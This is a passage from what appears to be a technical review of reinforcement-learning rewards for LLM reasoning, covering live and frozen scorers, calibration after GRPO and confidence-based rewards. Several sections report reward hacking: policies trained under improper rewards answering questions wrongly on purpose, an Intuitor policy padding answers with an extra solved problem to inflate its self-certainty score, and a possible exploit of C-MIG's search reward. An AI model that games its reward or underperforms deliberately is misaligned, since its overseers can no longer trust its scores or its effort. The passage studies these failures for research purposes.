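| Of the reference answer, after this prefix | An answer forced now is correct | Progressive confidence shaping |
| Of the reference answer, after this prefix | The policy continues reasoning and ends with a correct answer | PACR, MIG, SHAPE |
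| Of the answer the policy itself prefers | That answer is correct | Majority voting and other rewards for self-confidence |

The first match holds almost by definition for a live scorer. If the policy draws its answer from the same probabilities that the trainer reads, an answer with a probability of 0.3 comes up 30% of the time, whatever the parameters are. The match fails only for practical reasons, such as the policy writing the correct answer in another form or the trainer changing the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the policy always gives its most probable answer, so a reference answer with a probability of 0.4 never appears if another answer has 0.5. MIG's score is also an average per token, so for an answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, it corresponds to 0.5, although the whole answer has a probability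 of 0.25.

An overconfident policy passes this test too. Suppose a policy gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 questions. The top answer is right on 60 of them, and on the other 40 the reference answer gets the remaining 0.05. The average probability of the reference answer is then 0.59, which equals the expected accuracy of the policy's sampled answers. But the policy is overconfident, because it gives 95% probability to top answers that are right only 60% of the time.

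Progress rewards need scores that match the policy's chance of eventual success, and nothing guarantees that match. Halfway through a long derivation, forced answers may be wrong even though the policy will usually succeed if it continues. A trainer who checked the scores only against forced answers would miss this difference. MIG's test on grade-school problems did compare scores with eventual success and found a rank correlation of 0.62, but a rank correlation measures only whether the order is right. MRT, in the form that Ai and colleagues print, doesn't need scores to match either forced-answer accuracy or eventual success, because its potential is only a baseline.

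### How sharpening changes the gains

Training can make a policy's answer probabilities more extreme without changing how it ranks the answers. A simple way to model this sharpening is to double the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the reference answer after every prefix. When there are only two possible answers, this is equivalent to halving the temperature. If the policy's confidence in the reference answer was 0.4 after one prefix and 0.7 after a later one, those values become 0.31 and 0.84. The gain between them grows from 0.30 to 0.54, although the reasoning is unchanged.

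Other steps lose value.

| Probability before and after the step | Gain | Gain after sharpening | Log gain | Log gain after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 2.54 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

With plain probabilities, sharpening shifts reward towards steps that cross 0.5. Before sharpening, a step from 0.7 to 0.95 earns more than a step from 0.4 to 0.6. Afterwards, the first step earns less than half as much as the second. SHAPE adds differences like these directly to its advantages, so sharpening would change which segment it favours. With logarithms, reward shifts towards steps that start from a low probability. Group normalisation cannot undo these shifts, because some gains grow while others shrink.

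The sharpened scores still match the first event in the table, because a forced answer after the second prefix is correct 84% of the time. But the chance of eventual success may hardly have changed, because the answer is usually almost certain once the reasoning is finished, and sharpening 0.99 to 0.9999 makes little difference. If the chances of eventual success are still 0.4 and 0.7, the new gain overstates the progress by 0.24. The policy also becomes overconfident in its own answers. If it used to assign its top answers a probability of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time, it now assigns them 0.84 with the same accuracy.

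### Does outcome training cause overconfidence?

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Positive calibration error (PCE) adds up the gaps only for bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its confidence became high and nearly uniform. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as a product of token probabilities, which would normally be close to zero over a response of several hundred tokens, so the confidence figures probably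 refer to the answer alone.

The text presents the PCE figures as AIME24 results, but the results table lists them as averages over five benchmarks. The trained model's PCE of 0.362 is also larger than its ECE of 0.248, which is impossible if both use the same answers and bins, because PCE leaves out some of the terms in ECE. When the model stated its confidence in words instead, PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

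Two other papers measured models before and after GRPO. Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, used the geometric mean of all token probabilities in a response, which measures how predictable the text is more than how likely the answer is to be right. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a probe, a small network that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the policy's internal state.

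| Policy and test | Source of confidence | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, five mathematics benchmarks | Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | Ma and colleagues |
| The same | Stated in words | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | Ma and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, logic puzzles | Token probabilities | 5.8% → 38.1% | 0.705 → 0.497 | Liu and colleagues |
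| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six mathematics benchmarks | Token probabilities | 34.3% → 42.8% | 0.575 → 0.501 | Liu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B, five mathematics benchmarks | Trained probe | 54.3% → 62.1% | 0.101 → 0.130 | Wang, Zuo and colleagues |

ECE fell in four of the five rows, but this doesn't mean that the policies became more cautious. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 0.92 before training and 0.93 after. The gap narrowed because its accuracy rose a little, while its confidence hardly changed. Ma and colleagues introduce PCE because ECE can fall simply through improved accuracy, but higher accuracy in an overconfident bin lowers PCE too.

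In the last row, ECE rose but PCE stayed almost the same (0.066 before and 0.065 after), so the added error came from bins in which the probe was underconfident. Overconfidence grew on the hardest tests, however, from 0.089 to 0.108 on AIME24 and from 0.155 to 0.195 on AIME25. Outside mathematics, the same training improved calibration, lowering ECE from 0.182 to 0.130 on coding problems, from 0.336 to 0.154 on logic questions and from 0.263 to 0.054 on graduate-level science. Because each model gets a new probe, these results reflect what a probe can learn to read from the model's internal state, which may differ from the answer probabilities that a live scorer would use.

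Ma and colleagues report a fall in AUROC that is harder to attribute to changing accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. It fell from 0.796 before training to 0.749 after for token probabilities, and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, even though the model was right more often after training.

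### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for overconfidence. The first is their claim that, unless the trainer explicitly rewards variety, the best policy for an outcome reward puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that this policy is one of the best. A policy that divides its probability between two correct responses is right just as often, so maximizing the reward does not require the policy to collapse onto one response.

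The second is a conflict between gradients. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time, with a confidence of 0.9 in its correct responses and 0.8 in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. A calibration objective with a target of 0.5 tries to lower the average, and one way to do so is to write more of the less confident responses, which are the wrong ones. Outcome training pulls the other way. Let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence attached to response $y$, $c$ the average confidence, and $\ell$ the calibration loss. With a suitable measure of distance between policies, the inner product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is

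$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\phi\big)$$

This is negative, meaning that the objectives conflict, if the policy is overconfident and its correct responses tend to have higher confidence.

The derivation keeps the target fixed at 0.5, although outcome training raises it. If the policy learns to write correct responses 60% of the time, its average confidence is 0.86 and the gap shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26. More generally, when the confidence attached to each response stays the same, moving probability towards correct responses raises accuracy in proportion to the variance of $R$ and average confidence in proportion to the covariance of $R$ and $\phi$. The covariance cannot exceed the variance because confidences lie between 0 and 1. Overconfidence can therefore grow only if the updates also change the confidence attached to given responses, which for a live scorer means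 changing its scores for the same text.

Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about binary rewards. Their regulariser pushes the confidence in each response towards that response's outcome. In the example, it raises the 0.9 towards 1 and lowers the 0.8 towards 0, the same directions as outcome training. The conclusions differ because Ma and colleagues calibrate the average confidence on a question, while Liu and colleagues calibrate each response separately.

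Better calibration can come with lower accuracy even when the two agree in direction. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight of their regulariser from 0.01 to 0.5, ECE on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.491 to 0.464, and accuracy fell from 44.6% to 43.4%. They suggest that a heavy regulariser makes the update steps too large. Even the lowest of these accuracies was slightly above GRPO's 42.8%.

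They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, citing *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) for the finding that it produces uncalibrated confidence. For example, this can happen when the policy forecasts an event that has an 80% chance, all attempts in a group share the same outcome, and the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Raising a forecast of 0.8 by 0.01 gains about 0.004 if the event happens and loses about 0.016 if it doesn't. The gain is four times as likely, so the two cancel on average, and 0.8 is the best forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the rewards to the same spread whether or not the event happens. The gain and the loss are then the same size, but the gain is still four times as likely, so training pushes the forecast towards 1. Attempts at a mathematics question have separate outcomes, so this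 calculation doesn't directly apply to them.

### Committing to an answer early

A policy can also become certain sooner, which is different from being too certain at the end. Gai and colleagues argue that outcome training has this effect. In their Countdown runs with Qwen2.5-3B, some checkpoints stopped writing reasoning and gave only the final equation. When told to write out its thinking, one of these checkpoints solved 59% of 100 puzzles, compared with 98% for a normally trained model that still wrote out its steps. Its reasoning contained 169 flaws, compared with 2 for the other model. The share of correct forced answers clearly rose with position in the text (a rank correlation above 0.4) in only 45% of its attempts, compared with 76% for the other model.

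Progressive confidence shaping penalises a quantity that is more negative when correct forced answers come later in the attempt. Under plain GRPO, its average was −0.276 on easy puzzles and −0.018 on hard ones. With shaping, the average was −0.444 on easy puzzles and −0.298 on hard ones.

The value for hard puzzles can be misleading, because the measure is also close to zero when the policy fails and none of its forced answers are right. Plain GRPO solved only 19.1% of the hard puzzles. A rough correction is to divide each value by the accuracy, assuming that failed attempts contribute nothing. This gives −0.09 for plain GRPO and −0.49 for shaping, so most of the difference remains. But this difference is between two kinds of training, so it is weaker evidence that outcome training makes a policy commit earlier than it did at the start.

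Gai and colleagues attribute the pattern to early training, when the policy rarely produces reasoning that builds up to an answer on hard problems, so the outcome reward has little of it to reinforce. Among Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones committed earlier on chemistry questions even before any reinforcement learning. Some of a trained policy's early certainty may therefore predate reinforcement learning.

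In a related finding, Wang, Zuo and colleagues report that their GRPO model used self-correcting phrases, such as "wait", much less often on AIME25 than the starting model did.

When a model commits to an answer early, the later steps of its attempt can receive little progress reward, even if the answer is right. Memorised answers have a similar effect.

### A confidence reward that improved calibration

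van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, report that training on a model's own confidence restores its calibration. In their method, RLSF, a frozen copy of the model writes ten responses to each question, each starting with a different likely first token. Confidence is the average gap between the most probable and the second most probable token over the answer. The trainer uses these confidences to rank the responses, trains a reward model on the rankings and then trains the policy with PPO. No reference answers are involved. The table gives the results, with ECE in percentage points.

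| Policy | Test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | ARC Easy (school science) | 97.0% → 97.0% | 16.1 → 5.1 |
| Phi-2 | CommonsenseQA | 54.5% → 61.1% | 25.1 → 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiArith | 79.4% → 78.1% | 20.8 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 53.7% → 58.6% | 42.9 → 41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 98.1% → 98.8% | 7.4 → 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 85.6% → 88.1% | 12.2 → 12.5 |

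The paper claims better calibration on all tasks, but the last two rows show slightly worse calibration. Little of the largest improvement came from reducing overconfidence. Gemma 2 got only 3% of the ARC questions wrong, and PCE cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so at least 13 of the 16 points of calibration error came from underconfidence, which a reward for confidence could well correct. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 6.7 points and ECE fell by 5.5, as would happen if average confidence had barely changed.

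RLSF shows that rewarding confidence need not harm calibration, though it doesn't show that such a reward corrects overconfidence. Calibration was likely unharmed because the confidences come from a frozen copy, so the policy cannot change them during the run the way it can change the votes in live majority voting.

In the same experiments, van Niekerk and colleagues trained the two models in the arithmetic tests with URM, a public reward model. ECE rose on every arithmetic test, for example from 42.9 to 51.2 for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, and accuracy fell. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a finding in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that may explain this. The reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. A program that checks only the final answer does not reward stated confidence, so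 results from preference training are weak evidence about the effects of outcome rewards.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Calibration-aware methods usually make the policy state a confidence $c$ after its answer and include $c$ in the reward. A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance that the answer is right. The Brier score, for instance, deducts the squared difference between $c$ and the outcome.

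A proper scoring rule on its own gives the policy a reason to answer badly. Suppose it has a 60% chance of solving a question. If it tries and honestly states 0.6, its average Brier reward is −0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0, its reward is 0. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), adds the outcome reward:

$$r = R - (R - c)^2$$

The honest attempt now earns 0.36 on average, and the deliberate failure still earns 0. In general, an honest policy with a chance $p$ of success earns $p^2$ on average, so becoming more likely to be right always raises its average reward.

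Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have this property. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The policy has no incentive to misstate its confidence or to fail on purpose if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+)$$

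where $f(0^+)$ and $g(0^+)$ are the limits as $c$ approaches 0. The equality makes the scoring rule proper, and the last condition ensures that a correct answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. An ordinary outcome reward meets these conditions only in a weak sense, since it ignores $c$ and does not favour honesty either. A Brier penalty with more than the weight of the outcome reward fails them. With a weight of 2, an honest policy with a 30% chance of success earns −0.12 on average and would do better to fail deliberately.

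Tan and colleagues compared rewards that meet the conditions with rewards that break them, using mathematics problems and questions about supplied texts. Some of the rewards that break the conditions led policies to answer selected questions wrongly, while those that meet them were resistant to this. Tan and colleagues report that Damani and colleagues had tried rewards that break the conditions and found no concrete evidence of this behaviour on practical datasets.

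Rewards that meet the conditions can still penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.5 or 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under the Brier score. Under another tested rule, with $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$, stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05 and stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.13. In the experiments, policies tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A trainer who mainly fears overconfidence can therefore choose a rule that penalizes it more.

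A reward that uses the policy's confidence can improve accuracy without encouraging calibration. *ConSteer-RL*, which Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed, adds a bonus for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong one, each proportional to the policy's token confidence $c$. The average reward is linear in $c$, so the best confidence is always one of the extremes. With equal weights, a policy with a 60% chance of success would maximize its average reward with a confidence of 1 rather than 0.6. The method improved average accuracy over GRPO by 2.3 to 4.0 points on three Qwen models.

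### Separating the objectives, and margins along the way

DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, trains one model on both objectives but applies them to different tokens. The policy writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The outcome advantage applies only to tokens before the marker, and the calibration advantage only to the confidence tokens. The confidence target mixes the attempt's own outcome with its group's success rate, and the reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and that target.

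Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a group's attempts are correct and the mixture weights the group's success rate and the attempt's own correctness equally, so the target is 0.85 for a correct attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. A policy that can't tell which attempts are right does best by always stating 0.85, because absolute distance favors the more common target. Using the group's success rate alone would remove this bias, but the confidence could then no longer distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. When Ma and colleagues tried it, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.209. Applying both objectives to all tokens was worse, with an ECE of 0.258 and an accuracy of 57.3% instead of 60.8%.

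RLCM, the method of Wang, Zuo and colleagues, is closer to a progress reward because it deals with confidence at several points in an attempt. At each point, the policy answers several times, and the share of correct answers shows whether the prefix is solvable, meaning that at least half are right. The probe gives its own estimate $C_b$. The trainer adds a tenth of the following margin to the outcome reward:

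$$R_{\text{margin}}=\operatorname{mean}\big(C_b:\text{solvable}\big)-\operatorname{mean}\big(C_b:\text{not solvable}\big)$$

The probe learns from the forced answers throughout the run, but its gradient does not update the policy. The margin affects the policy only by favouring attempts where the probe separates solvable from unsolvable prefixes.

If one of the two groups is empty, its mean counts as zero. An attempt whose prefixes are all solvable, with the probe at 0.9 throughout, therefore gets a margin of 0.9, while one that moves from unsolvable prefixes at 0.1 to solvable ones at 0.9 gets 0.8. This means the reward is slightly higher for early certainty, which progressive confidence shaping penalises, though at a weight of 0.1 the difference is only 0.01.

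The next table shows what the remedies cost. Each block comes from one paper and averages five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** (Ma and colleagues) | | | |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated in words | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated in words | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| C²GSPG | Token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.230 |
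| DCPO | Stated in words | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| **R1-distilled Qwen-7B** (Wang, Zuo and colleagues) | | | |
| GRPO | Trained probe | 62.1% | 0.130 |
| RLCR | Stated in words | 61.0% | 0.189 |
| C²GSPG | Token probabilities | 61.8% | 0.232 |
| RLCM | Trained probe | 61.8% | 0.091 |

How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on which version of GRPO it is compared with. On Qwen3-8B, it was 3.9 points less accurate than ordinary GRPO, but GRPO itself lost 3.0 points when it had to state a confidence. Against that version, RLCR lost 0.9 points, with a large drop on AIME24 (40.0% to 32.8%) and gains on three easier tests. C²GSPG's results were also inconsistent, with lower accuracy than GRPO in both of these comparisons but higher accuracy in Liu and colleagues' own. In each block, the paper's proposed method has the lowest ECE, but the competing methods may have been tuned less carefully.

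When confidence is penalized seems to matter at least as much as the formula used. Wang, Zuo and colleagues applied a Brier penalty to the probe's confidence either at the end of the attempt or at the intermediate points. On AIME24, ECE was 0.224 with the penalty at the end and 0.064 with the penalty at the intermediate points, while accuracy was almost the same (49.6% and 49.3%). Replacing the intermediate penalty with the margin made little further difference on AIME24 but lowered ECE on AIME25 from 0.171 to 0.123. Penalizing confidence only at the end may therefore undercorrect the intermediate estimates that a progress reward needs.

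None of these remedies directly calibrates the score in PACR or MIG. That score is a log-probability, which is a proper scoring rule for the policy's answer probabilities. If the gradient flowed through the final score, training would push those probabilities towards calibration, at least on questions the policy has not memorised. MIG detaches the score, which removes this correction.

### The measurement that is missing

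The experiments described so far do not establish how well intermediate scores predict eventual success over the course of training with a progress reward. Wang, Zuo and colleagues come closest. They measured ECE at a range of token budgets and found it lowest for RLCM over almost the whole range, but they did so after training, through a probe, and for answers forced at each budget. Ai and colleagues used data from training to relate gains in potential to later success, but they fitted slopes to all the transitions together, so their results don't show whether the relation weakened as training went on.

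A direct test needs three runs from the same starting model, on the same questions:

1. training on outcomes alone;
2. training on outcomes and a progress reward from a live scorer;
3. training on outcomes and the same progress reward from a frozen scorer.

At ten checkpoints in each run, the experimenter would score two sets of prefixes, which end a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through attempts. One set would come from the starting model and stay the same, so any change in its scores must come from the scorer. The other would come from the current policy, because the reward applies to that text. Both should include training questions as well as unseen ones, to reveal memorised answers.

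From every prefix, the current policy would then finish the reasoning 32 times. With 200 questions, each set requires 19,200 continuations per checkpoint, and the standard error of each success rate is at most 0.09. The experimenter could fit

$$\ln\frac{V}{1-V}=a+b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the score, expressed as a probability, and $V$ the chance of eventual success. Perfect calibration gives $a=0$ and $b=1$. If sharpening doubled the log-odds of the scores and left eventual success unchanged, $b$ would fall from 1 to 0.5. Because the reward consists of differences, the analysis should also compare each gain in score with the corresponding gain in success.

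The outcome-only run is needed to separate the effect of the progress reward from that of outcome training. If $b$ fell equally in the first two runs, outcome training would be responsible. If $b$ fell faster with the live progress reward, and did so across several random seeds, that would be evidence that the reward damages the confidence it depends on.

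## Frozen scorers

The simplest way to keep the reward from moving is to stop updating the scorer. The trainer saves a copy of the policy before reinforcement learning starts, or picks some other model, and uses it to score every prefix until the run ends. The formulas for progress gains stay the same, with fixed parameters $\phi_0$ in place of the policy's current $\theta$. This solves several problems of live scoring, but over a whole run, training can push the policy toward text that the fixed scorer overrates.

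### What a frozen scorer costs

A frozen scorer needs memory for a second set of weights, which a live scorer does not. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB. A model in training needs several times as much memory, because it also has to store gradients and optimiser state.

Many trainers already keep a suitable frozen copy of the model in memory, because the usual KL penalty compares the policy with a reference model, typically a snapshot from just before reinforcement learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this model needs only forward passes, but that these can still take a lot of compute at scale because they cover every attempt in full. If the same copy also scores the reasoning, its weights take up no extra memory.

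The KL pass does only part of the computation that PACR and MIG need. It gives the probabilities of the tokens the policy generated, but PACR and MIG use the probability of the reference answer after each prefix. Suppose an attempt has 4,000 tokens in 20 equal steps, and the appended phrase and answer take 15 tokens. Scoring every prefix from scratch means processing 42,300 tokens. Reusing the intermediate results of the KL pass leaves only the 300 appended tokens to process. Forced-answer probes are more awkward because the frozen copy has to generate text as well as score it.

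*C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a different method from MIG despite its name, trains a policy to diagnose patients with the help of a search engine. Its frozen scorer of 3 billion parameters added 3.4% to the time for each step and 6.8 GB of memory per GPU. The scorer is separate from the KL reference, so these figures don't include any savings from using one model for both.

### What freezing fixes

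If the final potential stays in the sum, a frozen scorer gives the whole run one objective instead of a new one at each update. Rewards from steps 100 and 1,000 are also on the same scale. The score no longer depends on $\theta$, so the policy cannot raise it by changing the scorer, whether or not the trainer detaches the score. A chance association between a phrase and correct answers in one batch cannot make that phrase score higher in the next. Memorisation during training also does less damage, because the frozen scorer's starting estimate doesn't rise when the policy memorises an answer.

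Freezing the scorer doesn't fix faults in the reward rule. C-MIG's reward for searching, for example, compares successive rounds of retrieval. A round's gain is the rise in the log-probability of the correct diagnosis compared with the previous round's documents, and a round earns a reward only if its gain exceeds the one before. A policy could therefore search badly at first to make the next round's gain larger. Miao, Zeng and colleagues anticipated this and give no reward for retrieval if the first round doesn't help at all. But two rounds with gains of 0.1 and 1.9 still earn a reward, while gains of 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the same total, earn none. Every token the policy writes in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update would reinforce the weak first search too. The policy is not known to have exploited this weakness.

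### A change of meaning

With a frozen scorer, the potential measures the chance that the old model, rather than the current policy, would answer correctly if it had to stop at that prefix. The two chances are equal at the start of the run and diverge as the policy learns.

Suppose the policy has learned to solve counting problems with generating functions, a technique the old model handles badly. It can open an attempt in two ways:

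| First step | Current policy's chance of success | Frozen scorer's potential |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up a generating function | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Starts listing cases | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the frozen scorer gives the bare question 0.3, the better method, the generating function, has a progress gain of −0.1, while listing cases has a gain of +0.3. Under a rule like SHAPE's, with no length penalty, the generating function leads by 0.2 on outcomes and trails by $0.4\alpha$ on progress. It stays ahead by 0.08 with SHAPE's $\alpha$ of 0.3, but training would favour listing cases with any $\alpha$ above 0.5. The MRT formula that Ai and colleagues print would avoid this problem because it uses the potential only as a baseline.

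A frozen scorer can also make the opposite error by continuing to reward elementary steps that the old model needed but the current policy could skip. This may be welcome if the developer wants reasoning that a weaker model can follow, but it discourages short attempts.

In OPPO, Li, Miao and colleagues offer a stronger frozen model as an optional scorer. Such a model can follow more advanced reasoning, but the potential then reflects its chances of answering correctly rather than those of the model in training. The scorer may also be too capable. If it can answer 95% of the training questions without any reasoning, hardly any progress is left to measure.

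### Intuitor: when the policy exploited a fixed scorer

Earlier work on reward models had already established that a policy can over-optimise a fixed scorer, so that the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) for this and test whether it also happens with a model's own confidence. Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO but replaces the outcome reward with self-certainty:

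$$\mathrm{SC}_\phi(o)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot\mid q,o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $o$ is the response to question $q$, $|o|$ its length in tokens, $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and $p_\phi$ the scorer's distribution over the next token. The score is high when $p_\phi$ is far from $U$, and it uses no reference answer.

Intuitor normally uses a live scorer, the current policy. Zhao and colleagues compared one run using this scorer with one using the fixed base model. Both runs used 224 responses per update, a quarter of the usual 896. Around the 100th update, the policy with the fixed scorer learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses suddenly became much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. The run with the live scorer stayed stable.

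The exploit works because self-certainty is an average over everything the policy writes. If 400 tokens of real solution average 12 and 400 tokens of an easy, predictable problem average 18, adding the second problem raises the score from 12 to 15. Zhao and colleagues attribute the live scorer's resistance to the reward evolving with the policy. That doesn't explain why padding would stop raising the score, since an easy solved problem should also be predictable to a live scorer.

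In a run described in their appendix, they used the live scorer and the original settings to train a model with 7 billion parameters, and training collapsed at the start. The model already tended to solve the given problem and then move on to an unrelated one, and training strengthened this habit. Training became smooth after they simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate to $10^{-6}$ and increased the number of responses per question to sixteen. A live scorer therefore doesn't seem to prevent this behaviour reliably, and the settings matter a good deal.

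Detaching the score from the gradient also matters. When Zhao and colleagues let the optimiser raise self-certainty directly, through the gradient of the score, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. A stable run may have been too short to fail. In the larger comparison by He, Zuo and colleagues, live self-certainty declined slowly.

### How far the result carries over

Experiments with majority voting gave the opposite result. Shafayat and colleagues found that votes from the current model led to collapse on DAPO, while votes taken once from the starting model kept training stable. Freezing probably helped here because a fixed vote gives each question one target answer, and extra text can't earn more than the full reward for matching it. With a fixed self-certainty scorer, the policy can keep raising its score by adding text.

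PACR and MIG are closer to the fixed vote in this respect, because they score only the tokens of the reference answer. Appending an unrelated solved problem would not normally make the answer 8/5 more probable. Both methods also keep an outcome reward, which Intuitor lacks. If accuracy fell because the checking program read the answer to the appended problem, an outcome reward would have penalised the trick at once. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the scorers again with outcome rewards included. In another experiment, they averaged the advantages from self-certainty and outcomes and got 63.2% on MATH500, against 63.6% with outcomes alone and 61.2% with self-certainty alone.

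*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) compared scoring the model's own answer with scoring the reference answer. It added a reward for the probability of the answer after the reasoning, on a visual task where the outcome reward measures overlap with the correct region. After 100 updates, accuracy was almost the same (83.7% when scoring the model's own answer and 83.8% when scoring the reference answer). After 500, scoring the model's own answer had lowered accuracy by 0.6 points compared with training without this reward, while scoring the reference answer had raised it by 1.4. The differences are small and come from one task, but they fit the explanation that a model's probability for its own answer mostly reflects whether the answer agrees with the preceding reasoning, right or wrong.

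So Intuitor's result is good evidence that a policy can quickly exploit a fixed scorer that rates the policy's own free text, but it provides little evidence about one that rates a reference answer.

### Frozen against live scoring with a reference answer

C-MIG provides a more relevant comparison. Its score is the average log-probability per token of the correct diagnosis. The policy earns rewards when the documents it retrieves, or its summaries of them, raise this score. Miao, Zeng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B as the policy throughout and changed only the model that computes the score. The table shows the average of exact-match accuracy and a measure that gives partial credit for related diagnoses.

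| Scorer | MedDDx-Plus (training domain) | MedQA | MedXpertQA | RJUA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 46.36 | 8.85 | 8.23 | 21.61 | 21.26 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-3B | 59.92 | 10.85 | 9.71 | 18.38 | 24.72 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-32B | 61.67 | 9.47 | 10.37 | 19.17 | 25.17 |
| Frozen Baichuan2-13B | 63.54 | 10.15 | 8.12 | 18.99 | 25.20 |

The frozen 3-billion-parameter scorer beat the live one by 3.5 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from the training domain. On the other three tests, the frozen scorer averaged 13.0 and the live one 12.9, with the live scorer ahead on RJUA, a set of urology consultations. The result supports freezing the scorer for the kind of question the policy trained on, but doesn't settle which scorer is better for other kinds.

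Miao, Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to drift, since a live scorer gives the same document different values as training proceeds. Memorisation could also explain it. As the policy learned to guess diagnoses in the training domain from the symptoms alone, the documents would have added less to a live scorer's confidence, making the reward less informative. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. The live version also did unusually badly, given that the same system without any information-gain reward scored 50.06 in the training domain and IGPO, another method that uses the policy as its own scorer, reached 53.21. Poor tuning of the live version may explain part of the gap. The table also gives only one figure per scorer.

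C-MIG showed no sign of the failure that Zhao and colleagues saw. Diagnostic accuracy rose steadily through all 180 steps. So did the share of retrievals that contained the correct diagnosis, which a simple text match can check without the scorer. However, C-MIG's learning rate was $6\times10^{-7}$, one fiftieth of the usual setting for Intuitor's smaller models, so its policy probably changed much less in 180 steps than Intuitor's did in 100.

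Increasing the scorer's size from 3 to 32 billion parameters added only 0.45 points, and a scorer specialised in medicine did no better than a general one. *CoME* (2026), a paper on agents for mobile devices, tested how well models judge whether reasoning makes the right action more predictable. An untrained model reached a reward accuracy of 82.2%, close to the 84.7% of a trained reward model. Both results suggest that an ordinary model can do this kind of scoring. They don't settle whether an old model undervalues advanced reasoning, because recognising that a document supports a diagnosis is easier than following an unfamiliar proof. Miao, Zeng and colleagues also warn that a frozen scorer can pass on its clinical blind spots to the policy.

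### Systems in which only some parts are frozen

A scorer called a "teacher" may still change during training. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to read a long document in chunks and update a written memory after each one. A teacher then scores the new memory by the average probability it assigns to the memory's tokens. The teacher is the same model as the policy, but it sees only the relevant passages of each chunk. The published algorithm copies the latest policy into the teacher at every training step, so TAMTRL uses a live scorer with better information than the policy has.

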